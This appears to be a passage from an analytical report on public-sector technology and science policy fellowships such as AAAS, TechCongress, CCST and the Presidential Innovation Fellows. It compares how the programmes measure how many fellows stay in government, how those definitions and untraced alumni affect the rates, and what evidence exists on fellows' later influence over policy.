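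Schacht's second explanation is that fellows start looking for a government job too late. She recommends starting six to eight months before the fellowship ends. In a twelve-month fellowship, that is between the fourth and sixth months, when a newcomer may only just have learned how the agency works. The advice makes sense given how slowly the federal government hires. But FedManager reports no comparison between fellows who started early and those who started late, and early searchers may be the ones who most want to stay. Innovation fellows can extend their term to two years if the agency agrees, so one could check whether the extra time helps. That comparison would have a similar weakness, since agencies and fellows presumably extend the placements that are going well.

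Schacht recommends connecting the programmes' training and hiring standards better, which might help more fellows stay in government. If a fellow's selection and training already met the requirements for a permanent post, the fellow would have less to prove at the end of the year. Conversion to a permanent post, which the Presidential Management Fellows programme offered, is a stronger version of the same idea.

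The third explanation is that fellows leave because they are exhausted. Government work can be frustrating, and Schacht thinks a "super-hero mentality" makes it worse, presumably because people who arrive expecting to rescue an agency tire quickly. There is little evidence for this. Sarah Brooks, a former fellow who became the first chief design officer at Veterans Affairs, told FedScoop that every day was difficult but that she had never done more satisfying work. She left when the administration changed, which suggests that politics may sometimes matter more than fatigue.

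Pay and rank may also be reasons to leave, at least for the innovation fellows. They join at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, with a salary of $163,964 as of January 2024. Agencies have few permanent vacancies at that level. A fellow who wants to stay may have to accept a lower grade, while a technology company may offer much higher pay.

Schacht's fourth explanation is that some fellows see a chance to start a company that sells to the government, using open-source code, which anyone may copy and adapt. The number of vendors shows that many former fellows sold to government, but not that the prospect of doing so drew them away from a public job.

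### Whether leaving was the plan

Defenders of these programmes reply that the stays were meant to be short. FedScoop described the innovation fellowship as a way for technologists to join the government for a fixed time, work on a particular project and return to the private sector. A senior engineer who would never accept a civil service career might agree to a year, so that engineer's departure should not be counted as a loss.

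This is a good reply if the work continues after the fellow leaves. Yuen's project at Veterans Affairs, a system that supports clinical decisions, did continue. By the time Yuen returned, the department's staff had expanded it to affect every VA medical center in the country.

Other fellows found a year too short. Jeff Meisel, who worked at the Census Bureau, told FedScoop that he felt he had only just begun, and that he would need more than twelve months to leave his projects in good order. Grandison gave a similar reason for staying. If their experience is common, a one-year term may end just as the fellow becomes useful, which is a problem unless a permanent employee can take over the work.

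The programme has also used retention as evidence of its success. In the 2020 report, its executive director, Joshua Di Frances, wrote that fellows who stay ensure that civil servants' digital expertise "endures and grows". A programme that counts retention as a success must also count departures against itself to some extent. It could reasonably aim for some fellows to take permanent jobs and the rest to return to industry, but it would then need to decide roughly how many it hoped to keep.

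Since 2025, fellows have had less control over whether they stay. The Trump administration's dismissals of probationary and short-term workers in February 2025 reportedly included innovation fellows, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The administration also closed 18F and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, two offices where earlier fellows had an obvious next job. The fellowship survived, and GSA announced 17 new fellows at ten agencies for 2026, half the 34 that the programme reported for its 2020 class. Retention rates from the 2010s are therefore a doubtful guide to how many of the new fellows will stay.

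### Fellows who sell to the government

A fifth of 438 is about 88 people, so more fellows became vendors within two years than were working in government two jobs later. The two groups may overlap, because someone could sell to an agency for a year and then take a job there.

A fellow who becomes a vendor may still use what they learned in government. A small company whose founder understands an agency's computer systems may serve the agency better than a large contractor would. But the agency now has to buy that knowledge, and it may have less expertise on its own staff to judge whether the price is fair. Some vendors were already selling to government before they became fellows. FUSE Corps seems to have had an unusually high share of fellows who consulted for government before, during and after the fellowship.

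Schacht recommends a cooling-off period during which former fellows may not sell to the government. The best argument for it is that fellows can have conflicts of interest. Innovation fellows advise senior officials and help design systems, so a fellow who plans to start a company could steer an agency towards something the company would later sell. Even an honest fellow would leave knowing more about the agency's plans than rival bidders do.

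A waiting period looks less promising as a way to keep people in government. It would stop fellows from selling to an agency but not from taking private-sector work, so a fellow might go back to a software company. The agency would then lose that person as both an employee and a supplier. The rule might also put off applicants. The innovation fellowship deliberately recruits entrepreneurs, and a FUSE fellow who had been a government consultant would have to give up that livelihood for a time.

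A narrower rule could bar fellows only from selling to their host office, or from bidding on projects they had worked on. That would deal with the most serious conflicts and still let former fellows work for other agencies. Whether it would be enough depends on how many of the roughly 88 vendors sold to the office where they had been fellows.

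## The view that returning to science or industry is also a success: the AAAS record

A chemist who spends a year at the State Department and then goes back to her university lowers the fellowship's retention rate. AAAS would still count her year as a success, because it shares the founders' "humble" purpose and wants people outside government who understand how government works. AAAS's own figures suggest that about a quarter of fellows go back as she did, but there is little evidence about how they use the experience.

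### Why a return need not be a loss

On its alumni site, AAAS says the mission of its fellowships is to connect science with policy and foster "a network of science and engineering leaders who ...". Fellows can belong to such a network wherever they work. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* calls the programme "agnostic" about where fellows go next. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology* page lists leadership for "a strong science and technology enterprise" among the programme's aims, and that enterprise presumably includes universities and companies.

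Government depends on outsiders for much of its scientific knowledge. An agency that regulates pesticides, for example, needs studies from universities and test results from manufacturers. Former fellows are more likely than scientists who have never worked in government to know what kind of evidence the agency can use and when a comment can still change a rule. Officials can also phone a former colleague who still does research, which is useful because a physicist who stays in an agency for twenty years will know the agency well but may have fallen behind in physics.

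If the value of the fellowships lies in links between government and the rest of science, the programme needs people on both sides. If 50 of 100 former fellows work in government, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs with one person inside government and one outside. If 90 do, there are only 90 × 10 = 900. This count is crude, because most pairs will never have a reason to talk, but it shows why a supporter of the fellowships might prefer a 50% retention rate to a 90% one.

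If staying, returning and trying something new all count as successes, job figures cannot show that the programme has failed, so its supporters need evidence about what returners do differently. AAAS is also less neutral than the word "agnostic" suggests. In a 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, the programme's director, Rashada Alexander, said that it "does something unique in terms of supporting federal service" and pointed to the number of fellows who stay.

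### What the outcome figures count

Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* (2006) reported, without naming a source, that congressional fellows had split roughly into thirds over the years. AAAS later gave a breakdown for the whole programme in its FAQ, which an 80,000 Hours guide quotes. The guide is undated but probably comes from the late 2010s, since it mentions 3,000 alumni and AAAS now counts 4,645. A page on AAAS's alumni site, *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, now gives the split as half, a quarter and a quarter.

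| Date | Source | People covered | Stayed | Returned | Did something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Physics Today | Congressional fellows over the years | About a third, in policy | About a third, to academia | About a third |
| Probably late 2010s | AAAS, quoted by 80,000 Hours | All fellows, in the first year afterwards | 40–50%, in policy work | 20–25%, to their previous sector | 20–25% |
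| 2024 | Alexander, in Issues in Science and Technology | All fellows | 40–50%, in government | Not given | Not given |
| Undated, on the current site | AAAS | Each class, at the end of the fellowship | About half, in policy | About a quarter, to their previous field | About a quarter |

The 40–50% in AAAS's earlier answer is a figure for policy work, "not necessarily in federal government". Alexander used the same range for people who stay in local, regional or federal government. Both statements can be true only if nearly everyone who stayed in policy also worked for some level of government. Her own career shows the difference between policy work and government employment. She worked at the National Institutes of Health for ten years, two of them as a fellow, then moved to a nonprofit that funds agricultural research, and now runs the fellowships. It seems more likely that she was recalling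 the policy figure in conversation, so AAAS does not seem to have a reliable published figure for government employment alone.

The meaning of "returned" also changes from one figure to the next. A university chemist who takes a research job at a drug company has returned to her field but not her sector, while one who takes a university post in public policy has returned only to her sector. Some people could fit two categories at once. For example, contractors and postdoctoral researchers at government laboratories can become fellows, and one who later takes a policy job in an agency has both stayed in policy and returned to government.

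The ranges from the late 2010s add up to 100% only if each is at its highest. At their lowest they add up to 80%, which would leave one fellow in five unaccounted for. Some of those fellows may have been looking for work or may not have answered AAAS, or the ranges may reflect differences between classes.

The 2006 figure covers only fellows in Congress and looks back over many years, whereas the later ones include fellows in agencies and describe the time just after the fellowship. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the share staying in policy rose from a third to a half. Physics Today also followed up four congressional fellows from the previous class. Two were at a policy research institute, one was a policy analyst at the Forest Service, and the fourth was looking for a job in San Francisco. Four fellows are too few to prove anything, but three of them staying in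 policy fits a pattern in which many fellows stay at first and leave later.

Some fellows who stay in policy at first do so by extending their fellowship or starting another. *Science fellows find policy "a perfect fit"* (Matthews, 2012) describes what six physics-society fellows did after their year in Congress. Five had extended the fellowship or started a second one in an agency, and the sixth, Laura Berzak Hopkins, had taken a research post at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One of the five, Ashley White, had a second fellowship at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research, but intended to return to academia. If AAAS counts a second fellowship as policy work, White would count as having stayed in policy in the first year and might count as having returned to academia a year later.

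If 150 to 200 fellows finish each year, about as many as usually start, and a quarter of them go back to their previous field, that is only roughly 40 to 50 people a year.

### What AAAS has not published

These figures presumably come from alumni surveys. In AAAS's newsletter *May June 2019 Fellowship Focus*, the director described the programme as "data-driven" and asked former fellows to look out for a coming survey. AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2025* newsletter mentions another "recent survey", in which alumni said they were interested in working together to promote science, policy and public service. AAAS does not seem to have published the full results of either survey, with the questions and the numbers of people who were asked and who answered. There also seems to be no public, independent evaluation of the whole programme, and no public breakdown of the 4,645 alumni by employer. The share still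 in policy work after five or ten years is also missing, although the network argument is about whole careers.

Other programmes have published more. *From fellows to leaders* reports a 2025 survey of people who had held a World Health Organization fellowship in clinical research. The organisers had records of 128 fellows, but two had died and ten had email addresses that no longer worked. Of the other 116, 88 replied, a response rate of 75.8%. The typical respondent had finished seven years earlier. About 34% worked at universities, 25% at national research institutes and 9% at health ministries. Readers can work out how much the 28 people who did not reply could change each figure.

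AAAS has many more alumni to trace, and some left the programme fifty years ago. But the fellowship programme has 20 staff and an annual budget of more than $16 million, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*, so it could at least publish the date, sample and response rate of the surveys it has already run.

The agencies that host fellows do not supply the missing figures. NSF has taken more than 395 fellows since 2000, but it reports only that "many" go on to federal, nonprofit or private organisations and that others return to academia. USAID likewise reports that "many" of its fellows stayed, either on its permanent staff or with the outside organisations that carried out its projects. Even an exact count of people who "continued with USAID" would therefore combine government employees with people employed outside government.

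Comments from USAID fellows suggest that the chance of staying varied between offices. One wrote in 2018–19 that most of their office's previous fellows had stayed on in some role. Another reported that former fellows made up about a third of the office. In 2020–21, a different fellow was almost certain that their office lacked the money to hire them. If that was common, some people returned to science because there was no job for them, and their departure is a doubtful success even on the network view.

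The report has much better records of where fellows came from than of where they went. Of 109 entries, 67 (61%) list a university as the previous employer, 18 list government, 17 an institute and 7 private industry. The entries combine the yearly classes, so people who served for two years appear twice, and the total does not match the 133 fellows mentioned elsewhere in the report. The percentages are still a reasonable guide to who took part. The report lists the hours of training that each of the 38 fellows in 2020–21 completed, but its tables do not record anyone's next employer, so they don't show how many of the university researchers went back.

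### What former fellows say they gained

According to survey results on the AAAS alumni site, 76% of alumni "continued to advocate for specific policy", 88% gained lasting professional connections and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems. The page gives no date, sample size or response rate for these figures.

The 76% is the most useful of the three figures for this view because it describes something people did. It combines those who stayed in policy with those who left, but a rough calculation can separate them. Suppose half of the respondents worked in policy and all of them continued to advocate. They would account for 50 of the 76 percentage points, and the other 26 would come from the half who did something else, which means about 52% of that half continued to advocate. If some of the policy workers did not, the share among the others would be higher. On these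 assumptions, at least half of the people who left policy remained active in it to some degree, which would be a good result.

The calculation depends on the respondents being typical, but people who still care about policy are probably more likely to answer a survey from a policy fellowship. The response rate is missing. If half of all alumni answered, the true figure could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the others had continued to advocate, to 88%, if all of them had, though neither extreme is likely.

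The wording is also loose. Advocating for a policy could mean working on a bill for years or signing one letter. Many scientists translate scientific content as part of their jobs, whether or not they have been fellows. The word "continued" also doesn't specify when the advocacy began. According to USAID's report, applicants must already be committed to using their expertise to serve society and be aware of the political issues that influence policy, so many of them might have kept advocating without a fellowship.

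The network view also assumes that fellows learn how policy is made. USAID's year-end surveys give some evidence on this. Response rates usually can't be worked out from AAAS data, but here they can, and most fellows replied: 24 of 27 in 2018–19, 23 of 27 in 2019–20 and all 38 in 2020–21. They rated how far their work had improved their understanding of policymaking on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree", and the averages for the three years were 3.83, 4.65 and 4.00. Most fellows therefore seem to have felt that they learned something, but one wrote after two years that they knew less about policy and the federal government than they had expected to. Another wished they had known beforehand which posts were administrative rather than technical.

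### Whether returners do anything differently

A few former fellows have described how they used the experience in academic jobs. White said her time in a senator's office gave her a better view of how government policy affects higher education. Paul Rubin, who worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren as a fellow and is now an assistant professor of educational leadership and policy, told the University of Utah that the year was "very eye-opening." He recalled a colleague comparing the Senate to 100 small businesses, each with a senator as its chief executive. Knowing how the Senate works is useful for teaching education policy, but Rubin was interested in the subject before the fellowship and might have reached a similar job without it.

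AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2024* newsletter argues that fellows who return to academia can still influence science policy, and introduces three alumni in the Rocky Mountain region who do both. It also reports on ConSandra McNeil, a fellow at NSF from 2018 to 2020, who became interim vice president of research and economic development at Jackson State University. McNeil had received three promotions in higher education since the fellowship, which she said had "profoundly impacted" her career. These cases show that alumni can combine academic and policy work, but not how common this is, because AAAS chose them for a newsletter.

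Two fellows who worked at Canada's public health agency describe similar benefits in *Engaging Scientists in Science Policy*. They report that they learned practical policy skills and gained a wider professional network, including a group chat with other fellows. Like the American fellows, they write more about what they learned and whom they met than about what changed in their research or teaching.

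The clearest examples of fellows using the AAAS network involve people in or near government. In 2019 Abigail Regitsky, a recent fellow, joined the staff of a House committee on climate change whose staff director, Ana Unruh Cohen, had been a fellow in 2001–02. AAAS's *Nov Dec 19 Fellowship Focus*, which reported the appointment, quotes Regitsky as grateful for the connections she had made. Alexander found her job at the agricultural research foundation through other former fellows, and several USAID fellows had mentors who were former fellows. These examples suggest that the network is good at helping people find policy jobs, which supports the first view (that fellowships start government careers) at least as well as it supports the network view. To support the network view, we would need examples in which a scientist outside government used the connection to inform a decision, or an official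 used it to find an expert.

The organised network is also quite new. According to its *Jul-Aug 2023* newsletter, AAAS began its formal STPF Alumni Network as a pilot in 2023, when the fellowships were fifty years old. Former fellows had kept in touch before then, but in 2025 AAAS was still asking them whether they wanted an advisory board that could issue public statements separately from AAAS. So whatever individual alumni had achieved, the "collective power" that *Who We Are* attributes to the network was still largely a plan.

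Better evidence would not be hard to collect. One of the programme's stated aims is to help scientists do policy-relevant research. Publications, testimony to Congress and the membership of many federal advisory committees are public, so a researcher could count these for fellows who returned to universities and compare them with the same people's records before the fellowship.

AAAS also has a natural comparison group in the candidates it interviews but doesn't select. Its selection committees typically interview two candidates for every fellowship, according to USAID's report, so each class should have about as many unsuccessful interviewees as fellows. Most of them presumably stayed in science. If returning fellows testified or advised more often than these candidates, that would support the view much more strongly than any alumni survey. The selectors' preferences would still bias the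 comparison, but the committees score the candidates, so a study could focus on people with similar scores.

### How hard it is to go back to research

If returning to science or industry is a success, it should also be a realistic choice for fellows. 80,000 Hours warns that a year in government may make it harder to go back to academia, and that people who leave academia generally struggle to return. It gives the same warning about research jobs outside universities, but cites no data for either warning.

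The difficulty probably depends on whether the fellow has a university post waiting. Most USAID fellows probably did not, because in 58 of the 109 entries (53%) the fellow came from a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job that scientists often take between a doctorate and a permanent position. These fellows have to compete for academic jobs against people who spent the same year or two doing research and publishing papers.

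Fellows may have little chance to keep up their research. Alexander tells applicants that the fellowship "is not a research position". Georgetown University says that some offices allow fellows to continue academic research, but that this can be complicated at the National Institutes of Health, where fellows may be working for the institution that funds their grants. It recommends asking about this in placement interviews. A social scientist with a finished dataset could perhaps write papers in the evenings, but a biologist who needs a laboratory could not.

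The subject of the placement also matters. One USAID fellow wrote that a varied posting had renewed their commitment to their own field, "but now I have to go and start over in my old field", and advised others to look for a placement close to their expertise. This is a difficult example for the network view, because the fellowship made the person want to return to science but also made returning harder. It may not be typical, since host offices judged the placement directly relevant to the fellow's expertise in 41 of the 42 cases where they gave an answer. There was no answer for the other 67.

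A low rate of return would not by itself show that fellows can't go back, because many don't want to. Alexander had ruled out becoming an academic researcher before her fellowship started. Anna Quider, an astronomer whom Matthews interviewed, decided against a traditional academic career about halfway through graduate school. AAAS's figures do not distinguish fellows like these from those who applied for research jobs and failed to get them. Asking departing fellows which jobs they had applied for would separate the two groups.

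The best available numbers come from a Canadian programme, the Health System Impact Fellowship, which places researchers in health organisations. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* traced the jobs of 87 former fellows and found 32 of them (37%) in academia, more than in any other sector. Half of those 32 were assistant or associate professors, and 28% were doing further postdoctoral training. So a fair number of fellows got academic posts despite their time outside a university. However, they did research during their placements, which presumably gave them something to publish. AAAS fellows who spend two years writing memos and managing grants would probably find it harder to get such posts.

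There is even less evidence about returning to industry. Only 7 of USAID's 109 entries list a private company as the previous employer, and AAAS's figures don't separate people who went back to companies from those who went back to universities. Companies may care less than universities about a gap in publications. Some will value knowledge of how an agency makes decisions, but they may use it for their own benefit. A former fellow might help a manufacturer design a safer product or lobby against a safety rule, and both would count as the same outcome in AAAS's career figures.

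## Why published retention rates differ so widely

People who think fellowships start government careers can cite Horizon's retention rate of over 90%, while those who think fellows soon leave can cite Schacht's 17%. Much of this gap comes from what each programme counts. Two programmes each publish rates for their own alumni that differ by 40 or more percentage points. When the definitions match, programmes with no direct route to a permanent job have roughly 30–50% of fellows in government, while two programmes that lead into permanent jobs report 87%.

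### TechCongress: 27% or two-thirds

By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 technologists in Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 30 of them had moved into full-time jobs on congressional staffs, and that five members of the 2025 class were joining them. Those 35 make up 27% of the 130. Yet in an undated text on a job board, TechCongress writes that "over two-thirds of our fellows stay in the public sector".

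The closest dated version of the second figure is from June 2025, when TechCongress wrote that two-thirds of its alumni work in "the public sector and social impact spaces". "Social impact spaces" presumably covers nonprofits. That reading fits the breakdown in TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, in which about a third of fellows stay in the legislative or executive branch, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. Both figures can be true, but only if "public sector" includes think tanks and charities, which is not how most people use the term. The breakdown may be a few years old, since the same page gives a total of 95 fellows.

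The retention rate for these alumni is 27% if we count only congressional staff, about 33% if we add the executive branch, and about 67% if we add nonprofits. It is close to 100% if we count policy work in any sector, because TechCongress describes even the industry jobs as policy-oriented.

The narrow and broad rates suit different aims. Around 2018, TechCongress said it wanted to prove the value of technical knowledge so that Congress would hire people who had it. It also wanted to develop leaders who could connect government with the technology sector. The 27% rate is a fair measure of the first aim, but a former fellow at a software company could still serve the second.

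TechCongress has also had a target for the narrow rate. When the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million in about 2022, the hope was that a third of the new fellows would move into full-time positions. The record so far is a little below that. Two news reports on the grant, both reproduced by TechCongress, gave different figures for the record at the time. One gave 15 of the first 65 fellows in full-time roles (23%), and the other gave about 20 retained by Congress (31%). Even 15 fellows were a noticeable addition, since according to one of the reports, seven of about 3,500 congressional staffers had formal technical training in 2015.

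The 27% is slightly uncertain because the total number of fellows is uncertain. TechCongress gave its total as 123 in June 2025, and no new class seems to have started between then and December. The 130 may be rounded or include people already chosen for 2026. With 123 fellows, the rate would be 28%.

The total also includes the 14 fellows of 2025, some of whom had just finished. If the 2025 program followed the calendar announced for 2027, early-career fellows finished in October and mid-career fellows in December, so some of the nine who had not joined a congressional staff may still have been looking for work. If three of them later found staff jobs, the rate would rise to 29% of 130 or 31% of 123, a small change compared with the effect of including nonprofits.

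### California: more policy work, less state employment

CCST's fellowship shows a similar split. *15 Years of California’s Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*, an account in Issues in Science and Technology by people involved in running the programme, reports that about 84% of alumni worked in policy-related careers as of 2024. Of all alumni, 36% worked in California state government and 48% in "adjacent roles in Sacramento", so most of those in policy-related careers were not state employees.

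The article doesn't define an adjacent role. A brochure, CCST (2017), describes one former fellow who had become a senior policy analyst for the California Dental Association, a job that would presumably count as adjacent. Another was director of health for the city of New Haven, Connecticut, a government job that a count of California state jobs would leave out.

An earlier CCST report, *Elements of a Successful Science and Technology Policy Fellowship Program* (2016), lists the jobs of fellows from the first six years. Of the 59 who had finished, 24 worked for the state legislature or state agencies, three worked in federal agencies or Congress, and one ran a city's public health department. Another six had policy jobs in nongovernmental organisations, two worked for scientific societies, seven had gone into industry and 11 had returned to academia. Overall, 41% worked in state government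 and 47% in government at any level.

CCST reported that 70% of the 59 fellows, or about 41, were in policy-related work. The list accounts for only 54 fellows, and at most 36 of them have jobs that look like policy work, including the two at scientific societies. CCST may have counted the five missing fellows as policy workers, which would bring the total to 41, or it may have counted some of the jobs in industry or academia instead.

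Between 2016 and 2024, the share of alumni in state government fell from 41% to 36%, while the share in policy work rose from 70% to 84%. Readers could conclude that the programme was losing ground or gaining it, depending on which measure they used. Some alumni may have left state jobs for trade associations or consultancies, or CCST may have started to define policy work more broadly.

A selection effect is also possible. CCST initially chose fellows almost entirely for their academic achievements, but it changed the process over the first five years and now ranks scientific ability last of five criteria, behind qualities such as communication and commitment to the mission. People chosen this way might well be more likely to stay in policy even if the fellowship itself had no more effect than before.

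### Which employers count as public

In *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows*, 29% of the 87 alumni of Canada's Health System Impact Fellowship worked in public-sector organizations such as federal health agencies and provincial health authorities, and 37% worked in academia. Another 17% worked in hospital research departments and 3% in healthcare delivery. The remaining 14% were in private companies or nonprofits.

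The 29% depends on treating hospitals and universities as separate from the public sector, although Canadian governments fund much of their work. Adding the 18 people in hospital research and healthcare delivery to the 25 in the public sector raises the rate to 49%, and adding the 32 academics as well raises it to 86%. Neither addition would make sense for a programme that only wanted fellows to become civil servants, but this one also aimed to build research capacity in health organisations, so a hospital research job is the kind of result it wanted.

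The same choice arises in American studies, because professors at state universities are on a public payroll. Linos and colleagues counted state universities as education and academia, a sector where finalists were more likely than fellows to work. If many of those finalists worked at state universities, counting these universities as government would reduce the fellows' 30-point advantage.

### When programmes count, and "ever" against "now"

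Victoria Houed, a software engineer and product manager, became a TechCongress fellow in 2020 and worked for Speaker Nancy Pelosi. She then went to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, before becoming director of AI policy and strategy in a federal under secretary's office. By June 2025 she was working, apparently outside government, on a way for people to apply for government benefits by text message. She would count as having left government by her first job after the fellowship, but as working in government by her second, which is the one used in Schacht's count. She would also count as having worked in government at some point since the fellowship, but probably not as working there now.

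For a given group of fellows, an "ever" rate can't fall over time, but a "now" rate can. CCST's brochure states that half of its 69 fellows "have been hired" by the legislature or state agencies since completing their fellowship. The 2016 report counted 59 fellows, of whom 24 (41%) worked there at the time. The share working for the state could have reached half only if almost all of the ten new fellows had joined it and hardly any of the earlier 24 had left. More likely, the brochure included fellows who had already moved on. But elsewhere the brochure states that the state hired these fellows "at the end of their Fellowship", which would make the figure a count of first jobs.

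A "now" rate for all alumni can also stay steady while individual fellows leave, as long as new classes keep arriving. CCST had trained 172 fellows by 2024, about 113 of them since the 2016 count. If the 36% applies to all 172, about 62 were working for the state. All 59 earlier fellows could have left state jobs by then if 55% of the newer fellows held them. That is an extreme case, but CCST would have to publish a separate rate for each class to rule it out.

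Some high rates were measured before the fellows' later careers had begun. The U.S. Digital Corps places early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. GSA, which runs it, reported a "two-year retention rate of 97%" for the class that started in 2022. Since the fellowship lasts two years, this seems to be the share who completed it. GSA also reported that 95% of the graduates planned to stay in career civil service posts, which is about 92% of those who started if 97% graduated. The class finished in 2024, only months before the federal dismissals of early 2025, so the graduates' actual careers may have differed from their plans.

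The Canadian researchers found that employment information goes out of date quickly. Fellows had given their current employment in end-of-programme reports, but the researchers judged many of the answers too old to use, especially those from the 2017 and 2018 classes, and searched LinkedIn and other public sources instead. Their results cover people who had finished between one month and three years earlier, so they too describe early careers.

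### How much missing people can change a rate

Every programme loses touch with some of its alumni. If we know how many are missing, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible retention rates without guessing what those people are doing. Let *r* be the share of alumni who were traced and *p* the retention rate among them. The traced people who stayed make up *rp* of all alumni, and the missing people make up 1 − *r*. If none of the missing people stayed, the true rate is *rp*. If all of them stayed, it is *rp* + 1 − *r*. Therefore:

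rp ≤ true rate ≤ rp + 1 − r

In the Canadian study, 91 fellows had finished and the researchers traced 87, so *r* = 87/91, or 95.6%. Of those 87, 25 worked in the public sector, so *p* = 25/87, or 28.7%. The calculation is then:

- Lowest rate: 0.956 × 0.287 = 0.275, or 27.5%
- Highest rate: 0.275 + 0.044 = 0.319, or 31.9%

People missing from the data could therefore shift the published 29% by at most about three percentage points. Other problems, such as out-of-date LinkedIn profiles, could also make the figure wrong.

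The distance between the two limits is 1 − *r*, whatever the retention rate. The range is 25 points for a programme that traces three-quarters of its alumni and 50 points for one that traces half. Both limits are extreme, since the missing alumni are unlikely to have all made the same choice. We can't calculate a range for TechCongress's broad rate of two-thirds or CCST's of 84%, because neither organisation gives *r* for these rates.

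TechCongress's narrower figure is easier to interpret. It is the 35 fellows known to have joined a congressional staff divided by all 130 fellows, so anyone whose outcome is unknown counts as not having joined. The true share is therefore at least 27% and probably not much higher, because TechCongress tracks which fellows Congress hires and publishes their names and new jobs.

### What remains when the definitions match

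The table lists rates for government jobs first, then rates with broader definitions. One of the broader rates comes from the California Sea Grant State Fellowship, which places recent graduate students with public agencies and conservation organisations for a year. *How California Sea Grant’s State Fellowship Program Fuels Careers in Coastal Conservation* reports that 80% of each year's participants go on to jobs in policy or resource management, which could include managing a nature reserve for a charity. The AAAS figure is also for policy work, according to STPF Alumni's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. The newest Digital Corps figure comes from U.S. Digital Corps' *Celebrating largest ever digital corps graduating cohort*.

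| Programme | Rate | What counts as staying | Time of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Corps | 87% | Full-time government job | At graduation, 2026 | U.S. Digital Corps |
| Presidential Management Fellows | 87% | Permanent or fixed-term government post | After the two-year fellowship | OPM |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 53% | Government job | 2020 | Presidential Innovation Fellows |
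| CCST | 41% (24 of 59) | California state government | January 2016 | CCST |
| CCST | 36% | California state government | 2024 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| TechCongress | About 33% | Legislative or executive branch | After the fellowship; undated | TechCongress |
| Health System Impact | 29% (25 of 87) | Public sector, without hospitals or universities | Late 2021 | *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* |
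| TechCongress | 27% (35 of 130) | Congressional staff | December 2025 | TechCongress |
| Code for America, FUSE Corps and Presidential Innovation Fellows | 17% (76 of 438) | Government job | Two jobs after the fellowship | FedManager |
| CCST | 84% | Policy-related career | 2024 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| California Sea Grant | 80% | Policy or resource management | After the fellowship | *How California Sea Grant’s State Fellowship Program Fuels Careers in Coastal Conservation* |
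| TechCongress | About 67% | Public sector and "social impact" | June 2025 | TechCongress |
| AAAS | About 50% | Policy work | At the end of the fellowship | STPF Alumni |

The 17% is low partly because Schacht counted later than most programmes do. The other government-job rates for programmes without conversion range from 27% to 53%, partly because the TechCongress and CCST figures each leave out some levels or branches of government. The two programmes at 87% are far above that range, and differences in definition can't easily explain the gap.

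Conversion is the obvious explanation. The Presidential Management Fellows had a conversion route, and the Digital Corps, which GSA describes as a pipeline for early-career technologists, seems to work in much the same way. The Presidential Innovation Fellows are federal employees without a conversion route, and their retention rate is 34 points lower. Federal employment alone is therefore probably not enough to produce high retention.

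But the programmes at 87% also recruit people near the start of their careers, while the innovation fellows are already senior. A new graduate may accept an entry-level federal post that a senior engineer would turn down. These figures don't show how much of the difference is due to conversion and how much to career stage.

TechCongress places both early-career and mid-career fellows in Congress, and neither group has a conversion route. If it published a retention rate for each group, the difference would give some idea of how much career stage matters, although mid-career fellows also serve about two months longer.

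Career stage doesn't fully explain the differences among fellows with doctorates. In CCST's 2016 count, 11 of 59 former fellows (19%) were in academia, compared with 37% of the Canadian fellows. The Canadian fellows could spend up to 30% of their time on academic research and had a university supervisor, while CCST fellows spent the year on legislative work. This difference probably explains part of the gap, though the Canadian fellows may also have been more interested in research to begin with.

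The Canadian programme also asked 76 fellows about their career goals at the start. Overall, the goals matched the results quite well. For example, 32% wanted a research job inside a health organisation and 37% ended up with one. But only 54% of those who wanted such a job got one, compared with 40% of those who wanted a faculty post and 10% of those who wanted to lead a health organisation. So even when a retention rate matches the share of fellows who hoped to stay, many of those fellows may have left, while others who wanted to leave may have stayed.

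Some of the Canadian alumni may have found no suitable vacancy. Only 19 of the 87 (22%) worked for the organisation that had hosted them, and eight of those jobs were in the public sector. The researchers note that full-time research posts inside health organisations are still scarce, and that few organisations besides universities and teaching hospitals can hold federal research grants. A host may value a fellow but have no money for a salary once the fellowship funding ends. In California, by contrast, CCST reported that fellows who stayed with the state often worked in the office where they had been placed.

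None of these programmes seems to publish how many fellows looked for a government job, how many received an offer and how many accepted. These numbers would show whether a low rate was mainly due to fellows' choices or a shortage of jobs. If most of those who left wanted to stay but received no offer, funding permanent posts or creating a route from the fellowship into one could raise the rate considerably. Better pay or a more senior post might help if most turned offers down, but some would probably leave anyway.

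## Whether fellows gain influence over policy

Retention rates don't measure influence, since a former fellow who joins a senator's staff counts as retained even if the senator ignores her advice. People who credit fellows with influence usually mean that fellows change decisions during the placement, that they reach senior posts later, or that their presence changes what a legislature or agency does. The evidence on whether fellows change decisions during the placement comes mostly from fellows and their hosts. Some former fellows have had impressive careers, but no programme seems to publish how common such careers are. Political scientists have measured how experienced staff affect lawmaking in Congress, but they studied ordinary staff rather than fellows.

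### Decisions during the placement

In a survey after the first decade of California's CCST fellowship, 89% of 67 former fellows said that their legislative offices had changed course after the fellows gave input on incorrect technical interpretations, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. Bruce Alberts, a biochemist who backed the fellowship from the start, and four co-authors reported these results in Issues in Science and Technology (2025). CCST had 59 former fellows at the start of 2016 and added about ten a year, so the 67 were probably between two-thirds and three-quarters of everyone who had finished.

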